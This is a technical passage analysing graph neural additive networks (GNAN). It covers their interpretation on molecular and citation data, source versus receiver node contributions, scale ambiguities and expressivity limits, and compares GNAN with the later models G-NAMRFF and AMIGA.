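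Each shape function then has only two relevant values, $f_k(0)$ and $f_k(1)$. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add up the 14 values at 0 to get a bias, $b = \sum_k f_k(0) = -5.6672$. They can then set every $f_k(0)$ to zero and plot a single value for each type of atom. These 14 values, the bias and the plot of $\rho$ are the entire model. The weights in the plot of $\rho$ decline with distance. Calcium, sodium and lithium have positive values, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues interpret as raising the predicted risk of mutations, while nitrogen and phosphorus have slightly negative values.

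A graph neural additive network can be shown in two plots, and few other graph neural networks could be displayed this way. But using the plots takes more work than in a neural additive model for tables, where a reader only adds up the heights of a few curves, because every pair of atoms in a molecule adds a product to the score. A molecule of 30 atoms has 900 ordered pairs, counting each atom with itself.

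The bias is also easy to misread. It is part of every atom's feature term, so the model multiplies it by the distance weights and adds it up over the atoms. With the weights of the A–B–C example, the bias counts 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 times for node A, 1.5 times for B and 1.7 times for C, or 4.9 times in total. A bias of −5.6672 would therefore lower the score by 27.8. In a molecule with only two atoms, it would count 3 times and lower the score by 17.0. Because the bias's contribution depends on the molecule's size and shape, subtracting 5.67 once, as with an ordinary intercept, would give the wrong prediction.

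The zero line in the plot of atom types also has no definite meaning. Every atom has exactly one type, so adding 1 to all 14 values and subtracting 1 from the bias changes no prediction. This could turn nitrogen's slightly negative value into a positive one. The difference between two types' values stays the same, and it determines how the score changes if an atom of one type replaces an atom of the other in the same place. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in their own model by treating the atom type as a single variable with 14 categories and centring the categories' values over the training molecules.

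A more basic problem is that the reading above may have the two classes reversed. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that label 1 in this dataset denotes molecules that are *not* mutagenic, so a GNAN trained on the unmodified labels would give positive values to atoms that make a molecule look non-mutagenic. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check which label means mutagenic by counting the molecules with each label, since mutagens are the larger class.

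The protective value for nitrogen is surprising and worth checking, because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, as well known for its mutagenic effects. A reversed label would explain the value, but so would the arbitrary zero line. The value could also come from nitrogen in other surroundings, because GNAN gives a nitrogen atom the same feature term whether its neighbours are oxygens or carbons.

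### Rare atoms and loose ions

The plot of atom types doesn't show how many molecules each value is based on, but two papers on other methods provide a rough count. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) discards every molecule that contains an atom type with fewer than 50 occurrences, which leaves 4,308 of the 4,337 molecules. Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, end up with the same number of molecules and 10 atom types. The other four of the 14 types therefore occur in only 29 molecules in total, or 0.7% of the data.

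The four are probably the metals sodium, potassium, lithium and calcium. If so, the three atoms that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues single out as raising the risk are among those with the least evidence. A pattern in so few molecules could easily be due to chance. If only three molecules contained lithium, for example, all three would be mutagens about 17% of the time by chance, because 55% of all the molecules are mutagens. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues computed a bootstrap interval for the distance function in this model, but the atom types need an interval more than the distance function does.

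The metals are also unusual because in salts they are often ions with no bonds to the rest of the molecule. When kgcnn, a software library for graph networks, loads the dataset, it removes other unconnected atoms but keeps these four metals, and it warns users that loose ions remain. Homberg removed salts, mixtures and duplicates by hand, which left 4,247 molecules.

GNAN's equation can give a loose ion a large effect on a molecule's score. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, one of which is a loose ion while the rest are connected. The ion is the only node at infinite distance from each of the other 29 atoms, so the model doesn't divide its term by anything. The ion's term enters the score once with weight $\rho(1)$, at its own position, and 29 times with weight $\rho(0)$. If $\rho(1)$ is 1 and $\rho(0)$ is 0.1, the 29 terms with weight $\rho(0)$ have a total weight of 2.9, almost three times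 the weight of the ion's term at its own position. The same ion would have less effect in a smaller molecule because fewer atoms would add its term.

### What the heatmap adds

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also display the model as a heatmap, with a row for each atom type and a column for each distance. Each cell contains the product of the atom's value and the distance weight, with positive products in green and negative ones in red. A reader can see which atoms raise or lower the score, and from how far away.

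An advantage of the heatmap over the two separate plots is that its products stay the same when the feature functions double and the distance function halves, or when both change sign, which turns both plots upside down. The products still depend on how much of each atom's term has gone into the bias.

However, every row is the same distance profile multiplied by one number, so with 14 atom types and 10 distances, the 140 cells contain at most 23 independent numbers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read the cells for calcium at distances 0 and 1 as evidence that the presence of a calcium atom, or being close to one, contributes to mutagenicity. But if the calcium atoms in the data are loose ions, no atom is at distance 1 from them. The cell for distance 1 would then be the product of a distance weight learned from other atoms and a calcium value learned at other distances.

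The shared profile also limits corrections. A chemist who knew that calcium lowers the risk could correct the mistake by changing calcium's value, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest, but that would change the whole row. Correcting only the cell for distance 1 would require changing the weight at that distance, which all atoms share. Another option is to train several models and choose one that is accurate and agrees with established chemistry.

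Checking the distance function can be just as useful. In the Tolokers dataset, the nodes are workers on a crowdsourcing platform, the edges join people who worked on the same task, and the model predicts who got banned from a project. The whole model can be plotted as nine curves for the workers' profiles and performance and one for distance. If $\rho$ isn't zero at distance 1, a worker's predicted risk can depend on the records of co-workers. The platform might well decide that this is unfair, regardless of the effect on accuracy. An analyst could set $\rho$ to zero everywhere except at distance 0 and see how much worse the predictions become.

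### Three classes and three sets of curves

With more than two classes, every function has to output one number per class. For $C$ classes, both $f_k$ and $\rho$ return $C$ numbers, and GNAN multiplies the first by the first, the second by the second, and so on. Each class thus has its own score $s_c$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_C}}$$

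Bechler-Speicher and colleagues illustrate this with PubMed, a citation network of diabetes papers, and describe its three classes as type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes. Each of the 500 features measures how prominent one word is in a paper. They draw a word's three curves in the same plot, which matters because each class's probability depends on all three scores. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 66.5%. A word that adds 1 to the first score and 2 to the second changes the scores to 3, 3 and 0, which lowers the first class's probability to 48.8% even though the word raised its score.

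The curves for "insulin" are uninformative near zero, where the word is absent. They separate as the word becomes more frequent, and the curve for gestational diabetes behaves differently from those for the other two types. The curves for "diet" and "hepat" (the stem of words about the liver) both rise and fall, which a linear model couldn't represent.

The distance curves also differ between the classes. For type 2 diabetes, the weight approaches zero as distance grows. For the other two classes, it becomes negative, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe as a negative effect of distant papers. More precisely, a negative weight reverses the sign of a distant paper's contribution, so a word with a negative term would raise the score if it appeared in a distant paper.

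For the word "children", a heatmap for each class shows the word's curve multiplied by the distance weights. The authors interpret the heatmaps as showing that papers on type 1 diabetes and the papers connected to them seldom mention children, whereas papers on gestational diabetes often do. A doctor would find the type 1 result odd, because the disease often begins in childhood. It may be a quirk of this literature, but it would be worth first checking the class labels for errors, which would be much harder to notice with a black-box model.

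The paper also shows only 27 of the model's 1,500 word curves. Cora, a seven-class citation network with 1,433 words, would need more than 10,000 curves. The claim that a few figures describe the whole model is true for Mutagenicity and Tolokers, but only in principle for networks with large vocabularies.

### Variants with more capacity

Some tasks might need one feature to matter only at the node itself and another to matter across the whole graph. GNAN can't represent this with a single distance function. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose learning a separate distance function $\rho_k$ for each feature, which gives every row of the heatmap its own profile. There are then two curves to inspect per feature, a shape function and a distance function, but each product still contributes directly to the score. They leave testing how much this helps to future work.

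For graph tasks, they did try a readout layer. It applies a second shape function $\bar f_k$ to each feature's total over the whole graph, $[h]_k = \sum_i [h_i]_k$, before adding up the features:

$$s_G = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \bar f_k\big([h]_k\big)$$

With the extra layer, the model could learn that chlorine matters only above a certain amount, for example, but the cells of the heatmap would no longer show contributions to the score. If $\bar f(z) = \max(0, z-1)$, an atom that raises the total from 0.2 to 0.7 doesn't change the score, while one that raises it from 1.45 to 1.95 increases the score by 0.5. An atom's effect on the score therefore depends on the other atoms, so a reader also needs the second set of curves and the molecule's totals. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that the extra layer didn't improve performance, which makes it hard to justify.

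A third suggestion, which concerns only the shape of the curves, is to build the networks from splines. This could smooth the many word curves in the PubMed model that are step functions. The Tolokers curves are already smooth with ordinary ReLU units.

### The cost of comparing all pairs

GNAN needs the distance between every pair of nodes. The distances need to be calculated only once, before training, because the graph doesn't change. But the table of distances has $N^2$ entries for $N$ nodes, and the model has to combine the distance weights with the feature terms repeatedly during training.

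This is not a great burden for molecules. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues timed the training of several models on the same hardware. On Mutagenicity, GNAN took 193 seconds on average, compared with 60 for GIN, a widely used message-passing network. On three prediction tasks from QM9, whose molecules have about 18 atoms, GNAN took between 75 and 109 minutes, and GIN took between 41 and 45. These times also depend on each model's settings and on when training stopped, so they don't show how much time the distances alone add.

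Storing a distance weight for every pair of nodes can take too much memory on a large network. PubMed's 19,717 papers form 389 million ordered pairs. The ogb-arxiv citation network, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also used, has 169,343 nodes and 28.7 billion pairs. At four bytes each, the distance weights for just one of its 40 classes would need about 115 gigabytes. The graphics card in their experiments, an RTX 3090, has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a program must process such a network in parts or avoid storing the full table. A round of message passing on ogb-arxiv handles only its 1.2 million edges.

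If the learned weights are zero beyond a few steps, a program can drop pairs of nodes farther apart than that without changing any prediction. In the PubMed model, this would work for type 2 diabetes but not for the other two classes, whose weights stay negative at long distances.

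## What a node's contribution means

People who use GNAN on molecules want to know which atoms are responsible for a prediction. The score is a sum, and every term in it involves two nodes, the one whose features produce the term and the one whose representation includes it. An atom's contribution therefore depends on which of the two nodes we assign each term to.

### Two ways to divide one score

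In the earlier example, the path A–B–C has feature terms of 2, 0 and −1 and a score of 1.45. Here are all nine terms of that score:

| Counted at | From A | From B | From C | Receiver contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| **Source contribution** | 2.90 | 0 | −1.45 | 1.45 |

A node's receiver contribution is its row total, everything the model gathers at that node. Its source contribution is its column total, everything that comes from its own features, at whichever node the model counts it. Across all nodes, the receiver contributions add up to 1.45, and so do the source contributions.

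In symbols, let $F_j = \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$ be the feature term of node $j$, and let $w_{ij} = \rho(1/(1+\ell_{ij}))/n_i(\ell_{ij})$ be the weight it gets at node $i$. Then

$$s_G = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}F_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}F_j, \qquad C_j = F_j\sum_i w_{ij} = W_jF_j$$

where $R_i$ is a receiver contribution and $C_j$ a source contribution. The structural weight $W_j$ depends only on the graph and the distance function. It is 1.45 for A and C, and 2 for B.

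A's source contribution is the amount the score would fall, exactly 2.9, if A's feature term dropped from 2 to 0 and the graph stayed the same. The receiver contribution is more useful in node tasks, where it is the node's own score.

A node's source and receiver contributions can have opposite signs. If B's feature term were −0.1, its source contribution would be −0.2 but its receiver contribution would be +0.15. B's features would lower the graph's score, while a picture based on receiver contributions would show B raising it.

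### Relevance inherited from a neighbour

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, who proposed the rival model AMIGA in October 2026, object that GNAN's node scores are blurred. In their example, an edge joins node u, which has a feature term of 1, to node v, which has a feature term of 0. With a weight of 1 at distance 0 and 0.5 at distance 1, u gets a relevance of 1 and v gets 0.5. So v looks half as relevant as u just because the two nodes are neighbors.

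This is a fair objection to receiver contributions, but it doesn't apply to source contributions, which are 1.5 for u and 0 for v.

It is unclear which of the two GNAN should use. The version that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues published in 2024 has both. Equation (2), for the influence of a node on a single feature, gives the source contribution. Equation (3), for a node's total contribution, gives the receiver contribution, so Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues quoted it correctly. In the current revision, *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024), however, equation (3) sums over the receivers with the source fixed. The text still calls the result the contribution of "node i", although $i$ is now the summation index.

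PyTorch Geometric's implementation follows the source reading. In *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.mgnan*, the node importance function multiplies each node's feature term by its structural weight, and the function's documentation cites equation (3). *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) also uses source contributions.

*SUPERMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) extends GNAN to sets of graphs, such as a patient's blood tests. Like *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, it uses the receiver sum. Each test result is a node, and the size of its circle in the figures shows its contribution. The paper suggests that large contributions can reveal critical phases of a disease.

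The receiver sum could put such a phase at the wrong date. Suppose a patient has an abnormal result with a feature term of 3 and later a normal one with a feature term of 0. If the first result counts at the second with a weight of 0.8, the normal result gets a receiver contribution of 2.4. It would look almost as important as the abnormal one, which gets 3.0. The source contributions would be 5.4 and 0. (The total for a whole graph, such as all the measurements of one blood marker, is the same either way.)

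The same paper calls its importance scores "faithful by construction" because the model adds them up to get the prediction. The source contributions also add up to the prediction, so this property is not a reason to prefer one over the other. The choice also affects tests of explanations, since Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues scored GNAN on the relevances defined in the original GNAN paper.

### Contributions and removals

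A source contribution measures the effect of a node's features, not the effect of removing the node. In the example, B contributes nothing, but removing it leaves no path between A and C. If unconnected nodes have a weight of 0, this lowers the score from 1.45 to 1.00.

Kor Sade and colleagues may have found a practical case of this. Their system answers biomedical questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph, encoding it with a version of GNAN, and passing the result to a language model along with a text description of the graph. For a question about drugs that act on the gene MAPK1, three of about 200 nodes accounted for roughly 60% of the total importance. Yet keeping only the 25 highest-scoring nodes made the answers worse. The share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 29.3% to 21.2% on the larger graphs, which the system built by following several links from its starting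 nodes, and from 28.5% to 25.7% on the smaller graphs.

They attribute the drop to the loss of "bridge nodes", which have little importance themselves but connect the important ones. This is plausible, though they examined only one question in detail. Discarding everything outside the top 25 also removes a lot of text the language model could have used, possibly including some correct answers. The experiment also measured the language model's answers, not GNAN's score. The drop is still a good reason not to delete nodes just because their contributions are small.

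### Rescaling the two functions

As mentioned earlier, the feature functions can double while the distance function halves, or both can change sign, without changing any prediction. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues object that this leaves the scale of both plots open. For any nonzero number $\gamma$,

$$\rho(u)\,f(x) = \big[\gamma f(x)\big]\left[\frac{\rho(u)}{\gamma}\right]$$

Weight decay discourages very lopsided scales because it penalises large weights. But it doesn't affect the choice of sign, since reversing the sign of a network's last layer doesn't change the size of its weights.

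Rescaling doesn't change either kind of node contribution or the ratios within a plot. For example, if distance 1 has half the weight of distance 0, it has half the weight at every scale. But a reader can't interpret the height or sign of one curve by itself.

*Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* examines the distance function alone. This is reasonable for a single model because the ratio between the weights of near and distant points doesn't depend on the function's scale. To compare two models, though, an analyst should first put their curves on a common scale, for example by setting the weight at distance 0 to 1. The same applies to the bootstrap interval that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues drew around the distance function from 200 resamples of the Mutagenicity data. If each resample produces a model with its own scale, part of the interval's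 width comes from differences in scale that don't affect the predictions.

With several classes, each class has its own $\gamma$. In the PubMed model, negating the distance curve for gestational diabetes and all 500 of that class's word curves would not change any prediction. The negative weights at long distances can therefore be interpreted only relative to the weight at distance 0.

If each feature had its own distance function, it would also have its own $\gamma$, and the heights of different features' curves would no longer be comparable, even within one class.

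### Separating features from structure

Another objection from Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues is that the product mixes several effects. If $f(x) = 3+x$ and $\rho(u) = 2+u$, where $u$ is the transformed distance, then

$$\rho(u)\,f(x) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

A node's contribution contains a constant, an effect of the feature, an effect of distance and a joint effect of the two. GNAN's plots show the feature and distance factors but not these four parts.

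The objection is correct, but the parts aren't unique either, because they depend on a reference point, as they did for the product of two features in a table. The expansion above uses $u=0$, where the feature's effect is $2x$. At $u=1$, which represents the node itself, the effect is $3x$.

Once an analyst has chosen a reference, some of the separation is possible after training. Suppose the average feature term in the training data is 0.5. Each source contribution in the A–B–C example then splits into what an average node would add in that position, $0.5\,W_j$, and what the node's own features change, $W_j(F_j-0.5)$:

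| Node | Structural weight | Average node in this position | Own features | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.45 | 0.725 | +2.175 | 2.90 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0 |
| C | 1.45 | 0.725 | −2.175 | −1.45 |
| Total | 4.90 | 2.450 | −1.000 | 1.45 |

B no longer looks irrelevant, because an average node in its place would add 1 to the score, and B's features lower the score by 1 compared with that node. Whether a node has "no effect" therefore depends on the baseline, including for node v in the example of inherited relevance. AMIGA builds a similar separation into the model itself, with separate terms for features, structure and their interaction.

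### Different graphs with the same distances

GNAN represents a graph's structure only by the distances between nodes, so it can't distinguish the two six-node graphs described earlier, the triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$. In both graphs, the distances from any node to all six nodes, including itself, are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2.

GNAN's equation implies that averaging can also hide a difference in the number of edges. In an octahedron, each of the six corners has four neighbours and one corner at distance 2. These counts differ from those in $K_{3,3}$ and the prism, but GNAN divides the weight at each distance by the number of nodes there. Every corner therefore has the structural weight $\rho(1)+\rho(\tfrac12)+\rho(\tfrac13)$, the same as in the other two graphs. If all six nodes have the same features, the three graphs get the same score, although the octahedron has 12 edges and the others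 have nine each.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that standard message-passing networks can also fail to distinguish graphs that differ in simple patterns such as triangles. When all nodes have identical features, every node in $K_{3,3}$ and in the prism gets three identical messages in each round, so the networks can't tell these two graphs apart. But a network that adds up messages can tell the octahedron from both, because each of its nodes gets four. Such a network may also separate $K_{3,3}$ from the prism when the nodes have different features, which GNAN can't do.

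### When two nodes interact

The formula for source contributions also shows what GNAN can't learn about combinations of nodes. Its graph score is

$$s_G = \sum_j W_jF_j$$

where $W_j$ comes from the graph alone and $F_j$ from the features of node $j$ alone. No term depends on the features of two nodes together. If a chemist replaces one atom with another and the bonds stay the same, the score changes by the same amount whatever the other atoms are. The examples below are derivations from this equation, not experimental results.

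Consider two paths of four nodes, X–X–Y–Y and X–Y–X–Y. Only the first has an edge between two X nodes. A path looks the same from either end, so the two end nodes share one structural weight and the two middle nodes share another. Each path has one X and one Y at the ends, and one X and one Y in the middle. Their scores are therefore both

$$(W_{\text{end}} + W_{\text{middle}})(F_X + F_Y)$$

for every possible distance function and every set of feature functions. With feature terms of 2 for X and −1 for Y, and weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at distances 0 to 3, the contributions are:

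| Path | Contribution | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–X–Y–Y | Source | 3.10 | 3.90 | −1.95 | −1.55 | 3.50 |
| X–Y–X–Y | Source | 3.10 | −1.95 | 3.90 | −1.55 | 3.50 |
| X–X–Y–Y | Receiver | 2.70 | 2.05 | −0.35 | −0.90 | 3.50 |
| X–Y–X–Y | Receiver | 1.80 | −0.20 | 1.90 | 0 | 3.50 |

No GNAN can learn to detect an X–X bond in these two graphs. Message passing can do it in one round, because an X node can update differently depending on whether a message comes from another X or from a Y.

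The receiver contributions are misleading here. The X nodes have larger values when they are adjacent, because each one's value includes part of the other's term. Someone comparing pictures of the two paths might conclude that the model responds to the X–X bond, even though the bond has no effect on the score.

The variants of GNAN described earlier don't solve this. Even with a separate distance function for each feature, the two end nodes share a weight for that feature, and so do the two middle nodes. A readout layer doesn't help either, because it receives the same feature totals for both paths. Some later versions let one network process several features of a node together, but Kor Sade and colleagues point out that the restriction is on how nodes combine, not on how the model processes features within a node. They accept that the restriction limits the interactions their model can represent.

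In a node task, a node's score depends on which neighbours it has only through a sum. GNAN could learn that having neighbours of type X raises the score, but it couldn't learn to give a high score to exactly those nodes whose only neighbour is of the other type, because this is the exclusive-or pattern of the two lamp switches.

### The nitro group

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show two molecules from the Mutagenicity data in which the area of each atom represents its importance according to equation (3). In one molecule, a ring of carbon atoms stands out. In the other, an NO₂ group is relatively important for the prediction that the molecule is mutagenic. They say both patterns are well known for their mutagenic effects. GNAN can score the nitrogen and the two oxygens separately, but it cannot have discovered the NO₂ group as a unit, because the equation for the graph score has no term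 for the combination.

If hydrogen atoms are left out of the graphs, GNAN gives 2-nitropropane and N-methylacetohydroxamic acid the same score, even though only 2-nitropropane contains a nitro group. Both molecules then have the same shape, with a nitrogen and a carbon joined in the centre and two outer atoms attached to each. In 2-nitropropane, both oxygens are attached to the nitrogen and both outer carbons to the central carbon, while in N-methylacetohydroxamic acid each central atom has one oxygen and one carbon attached. The scores are the same because the four outer atoms all have the same structural weight, as do the two central ones, and both molecules have the same atoms in the centre and the same atoms on the outside. If the graphs include hydrogen atoms, the scores can differ, but only because the hydrogens change the structural weights and add terms of their own.

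The sign of the nitrogen's contribution is also a problem. Nitrogen's value in this model is slightly negative, and so is the bias in every atom's feature term. If the nitrogen's structural weight is positive, its source contribution must be negative, which counts against the molecule being mutagenic unless the class labels are reversed. Its receiver contribution could still be positive if its neighbours had large positive terms. The area of a circle doesn't show a contribution's sign.

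GNAN might still predict well for many molecules with nitro groups. For example, if most of the oxygens in the mutagenic molecules belonged to nitro groups, the model could learn a value for oxygen that reflects that link. It would then give the same value to oxygens in harmless surroundings. A chemist could check for this by comparing molecules that contain nitro groups with molecules that have the same atoms arranged differently.

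## Other ways of bringing graph structure into an additive model

GNAN applies a curve to each of a node's features before combining the nodes, so it can't respond to a bond between two particular kinds of atom. Later models change the order of these steps, or describe a node's position by more than its distances to other nodes. They can represent patterns that GNAN misses, but their plots are harder to interpret.

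### Mixing neighbours before applying the curves

Reddy, Saketh and Chandran (2025), in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, apply the curves last. Their model, G-NAMRFF, first spreads each feature over the graph with the normalised Laplacian $\tilde L$. This operation takes each node's value and subtracts a weighted sum of its neighbours' values:

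$$(\tilde L x)_i = x_i - \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of one feature at node $i$, and $d_i$ is the node's number of neighbours. Repeating the operation brings in nodes two steps away, then three, and so on. The model adds up the results of up to $R$ repetitions, with learned coefficients that all features share:

$$\tilde x = \alpha_0 x + \alpha_1 \tilde L x + \alpha_2 \tilde L^2 x + \dots + \alpha_R \tilde L^R x$$

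A separate curve for each feature then turns the filtered value into a term, and the node's score is the sum of these terms. For a graph task, the model sums the scores of all the nodes. The curves are sums of cosine waves with random frequencies, as in GP-NAM, so training only adjusts the weight of each wave and the coefficients.

This makes the model small. With 100 features, 100 waves and $R=5$, it has 10,006 parameters, while Reddy and colleagues count about 1.7 million for a comparable GNAN. It also needs no table of distances between all pairs of nodes. GNAN ran out of memory on ogbn-products, a very large network, but G-NAMRFF did not. However, G-NAMRFF can be slower to train. When Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues timed both models on Mutagenicity, G-NAMRFF took 838 seconds and GNAN took 193.

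The order of the steps matters for the two four-node paths that GNAN can't tell apart, X–X–Y–Y and X–Y–X–Y. Suppose the filter is a single application of $\tilde L$, and the feature is 1 for an X node and 0 for a Y node. The filtered values are:

| Path | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–X–Y–Y | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| X–Y–X–Y | 1.00 | −1.21 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.09 | 3.96 |

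If the curve were a straight line, both paths would get the same score because their filtered values have the same sum. With the curve $f(z)=z^2$, the scores are 0.42 and 3.96. G-NAMRFF can therefore learn to detect the X–X bond.

In exchange, the model loses GNAN's source contributions. Node 3 of the first path is a Y, yet it gets a term from the curve for X because its neighbour is an X. When several neighbours are X, the model applies a nonlinear curve to their combined value, so there is no unique way to divide the result among them. The receiver contributions are still exact, but source contributions would need an extra rule, such as dividing the result equally among the neighbours.

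Reddy and colleagues' published plots show each curve against a feature's raw values, although the curve's input is the filtered value. In their PubMed model, the word "children" favours type 1 diabetes, which makes more medical sense than GNAN's result for the same word. However, a paper that never mentions children still has a nonzero filtered value if papers linked to it do. Its term then differs from the curve's height at zero, and a reader can't find the term without knowing the paper's neighbours.

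The filter coefficients need care too. Reddy and colleagues interpret $\alpha_h$ as the weight of the neighbourhood $h$ steps away, and on Mutagenicity they found that the coefficients shrink as $h$ grows. But every power of $\tilde L$ also contains the node's own value and those of closer neighbours. Let $\hat A = I - \tilde L$ be the part that collects values from direct neighbours, where $I$ leaves values unchanged. For $R=2$, the filter is

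$$(\alpha_0+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,I \;-\; (\alpha_1+2\alpha_2)\,\hat A \;+\; \alpha_2\,\hat A^2$$

With coefficients of 1, −0.5 and 0.25, the weight on $\hat A$ is zero. In a graph without triangles, direct neighbours would then have no influence and nodes two steps away would have some, even though the coefficients shrink steadily. The expanded weights are easy to calculate and would be better to plot.

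The filter also removes the structure of some graphs altogether. If all nodes have the same features and the same number of neighbours, $\tilde L x$ is zero everywhere. G-NAMRFF then gives the same score to the triangular prism, $K_{3,3}$ and the octahedron, just as GNAN does.

### Describing a node by the motifs around it

AMIGA, the model of Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, replaces distances with counts of motifs. It counts how often each of the 29 connected patterns of three to five nodes occurs in the training graphs, ignoring the nodes' features. It counts only induced occurrences, so a triangle doesn't also count as a three-node path.

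To decide which patterns to keep, the program makes 500 randomised copies of the training graphs. It picks two edges, say a–b and c–d, replaces them with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times. Every node keeps its number of neighbours, but the larger patterns are scrambled. A motif enters the vocabulary if it is significantly more common in the real graphs than in the copies, after a correction for testing 29 patterns. Four motifs passed on Mutagenicity and 21 on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs. The selection doesn't use the labels, so it can drop a pattern that predicts the outcome well but is no more common than expected by chance.

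AMIGA then describes each node $v$ by its features $x_v$ and a list $c_v$, which records how many occurrences of each motif contain the node (on a standardised logarithmic scale). The score is

$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v \big[F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\big]$$

$F$ is the feature channel, $S$ the structure channel and $AB$ the interaction channel. Each of the four functions is a sum of curves, one per feature or one per motif. A node's term doesn't use its neighbours' features, so those features can't affect the node's relevance as they can under GNAN's receiver contributions.

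Two artificial tasks show what the structure and interaction channels add, using graphs with planted "houses", five-node motifs made of a square and a roof. When the target was the number of houses, adding the structure channel to the feature channel cut the mean absolute error from 5.15 to 0.01. When the target was the sum of the features inside the house, adding the interaction channel instead cut the error from 449.5 to 10.4. The second task requires both features and structure, because a feature counts only if its node is in a house.

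The interaction channel has the same kind of restriction as GNAN's heatmap. On Mutagenicity, the atom type is the only feature, so $A$ is one number per type. If bromine's interaction with one motif is twice as strong as sulfur's, it is twice as strong for every motif. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues chose this product so that readers have fewer curves to inspect. A separate function for each feature-motif pair would be more flexible, but 10 features and 20 motifs would then need 200 interaction functions instead of 30.

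### Graph-balanced centring and what the theorem covers

Constants could move between the channels, so AMIGA centres every curve. It averages each curve within each graph first and then across graphs, because an ordinary average over all training nodes would give large graphs more influence. Suppose one molecule has 10 atoms for which a curve returns 1, and another has 90 atoms for which it returns 0. AMIGA's average is 0.5, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.1.

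Centring also solves a problem with GNAN, which adds its bias many times in a large molecule. AMIGA adds its intercept $\beta_0$ once, and a molecule whose node terms average zero scores $\beta_0$ whatever its size. However, AMIGA has no direct term for the number of atoms, so it can learn an effect of size only through atom types and motifs that correlate with size.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the three channels are unique. Their theorem treats a node's whole feature list $x$ as one input and its whole motif list $c$ as another. Any function of $x$ and $c$ can be split into a constant, a part that depends only on $x$, a part that depends only on $c$ and a joint part. In exactly one such split, the two single-input parts average zero and the joint part averages zero over either input with the other held fixed. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition for two groups of inputs,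 with averages taken over a reference distribution in which features and motifs are independent. For AMIGA's node score, the parts are exactly $F$, $S$ and $AB$.

The paper acknowledges that the curves within a channel may not be unique, even though the channels are. If two motif counts always rise and fall together, part of the contribution of one curve in $S$ can be shifted to the other without changing the channel's output, as with the two thermometers. In the interaction channel, a training penalty fixes the relative sizes of $A$ and $B$, but different sets of curves can still produce the same product while attributing it to different pairs of features and motifs.

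The theorem makes the channels of one trained model well defined, but it doesn't guarantee that the training data determine them. The reference distribution includes combinations that never occur, such as a hydrogen atom with the motif counts of a carbon in a ring. Hydrogen normally forms only one bond, so it can't be part of a ring. Two trained models could agree on every real molecule but differ on these impossible atoms, and therefore have different channels.

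### A molecule with a score of −2.16

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues work through one molecule from Mutagenicity:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.67 |
| Feature channel | −0.70 |
| Structure channel | +0.12 |
| Interaction channel | −2.25 |
| Total | −2.16 |

In this dataset the positive class is non-mutagenic, so a score of −2.16 means a 90% probability that the molecule is a mutagen.

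Most of the score comes from three bromine atoms. Each contributes −0.87, of which −0.64 comes from the interaction between bromine and a motif labelled $m_3$. A nitrogen atom adds −0.40 through its type alone. Without the three interaction terms, the score would be −0.24 and the probability of mutagenicity only 56%.

AMIGA's explanations can cover single occurrences of a motif. If a bromine atom belongs to four occurrences of $m_3$, AMIGA takes the difference between the atom's motif terms and their values at zero occurrences, and assigns a quarter of it to each occurrence. The equal division is a convention, as it is for Shapley values. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that these amounts don't estimate what would happen if a chemist removed the motif.

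The motif $m_3$ is a shape without atom types, so the term of −0.64 applies to a bromine atom in that shape whatever the other atoms are. This is why AMIGA gives the two four-node paths the same score. In both graphs, each end node belongs to one three-node path, each middle node belongs to two, and all four nodes belong to the single four-node path. Each graph has one X and one Y at the ends and one X and one Y in the middle, so the same four node terms appear in both sums. Without hydrogens, 2-nitropropane and N-methylacetohydroxamic acid also get identical scores for the same reason.

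AMIGA and G-NAMRFF therefore fail on different graphs. AMIGA can separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$ by counting triangles, even if all the nodes are identical, but it can't detect an X–X bond in the two paths. G-NAMRFF can detect the bond but can't separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$ when all their nodes are identical. Including atom types in the motifs would let AMIGA detect the bond, but it would need a much larger vocabulary. With 14 atom types, the three-node path alone would become 1,470 different motifs.

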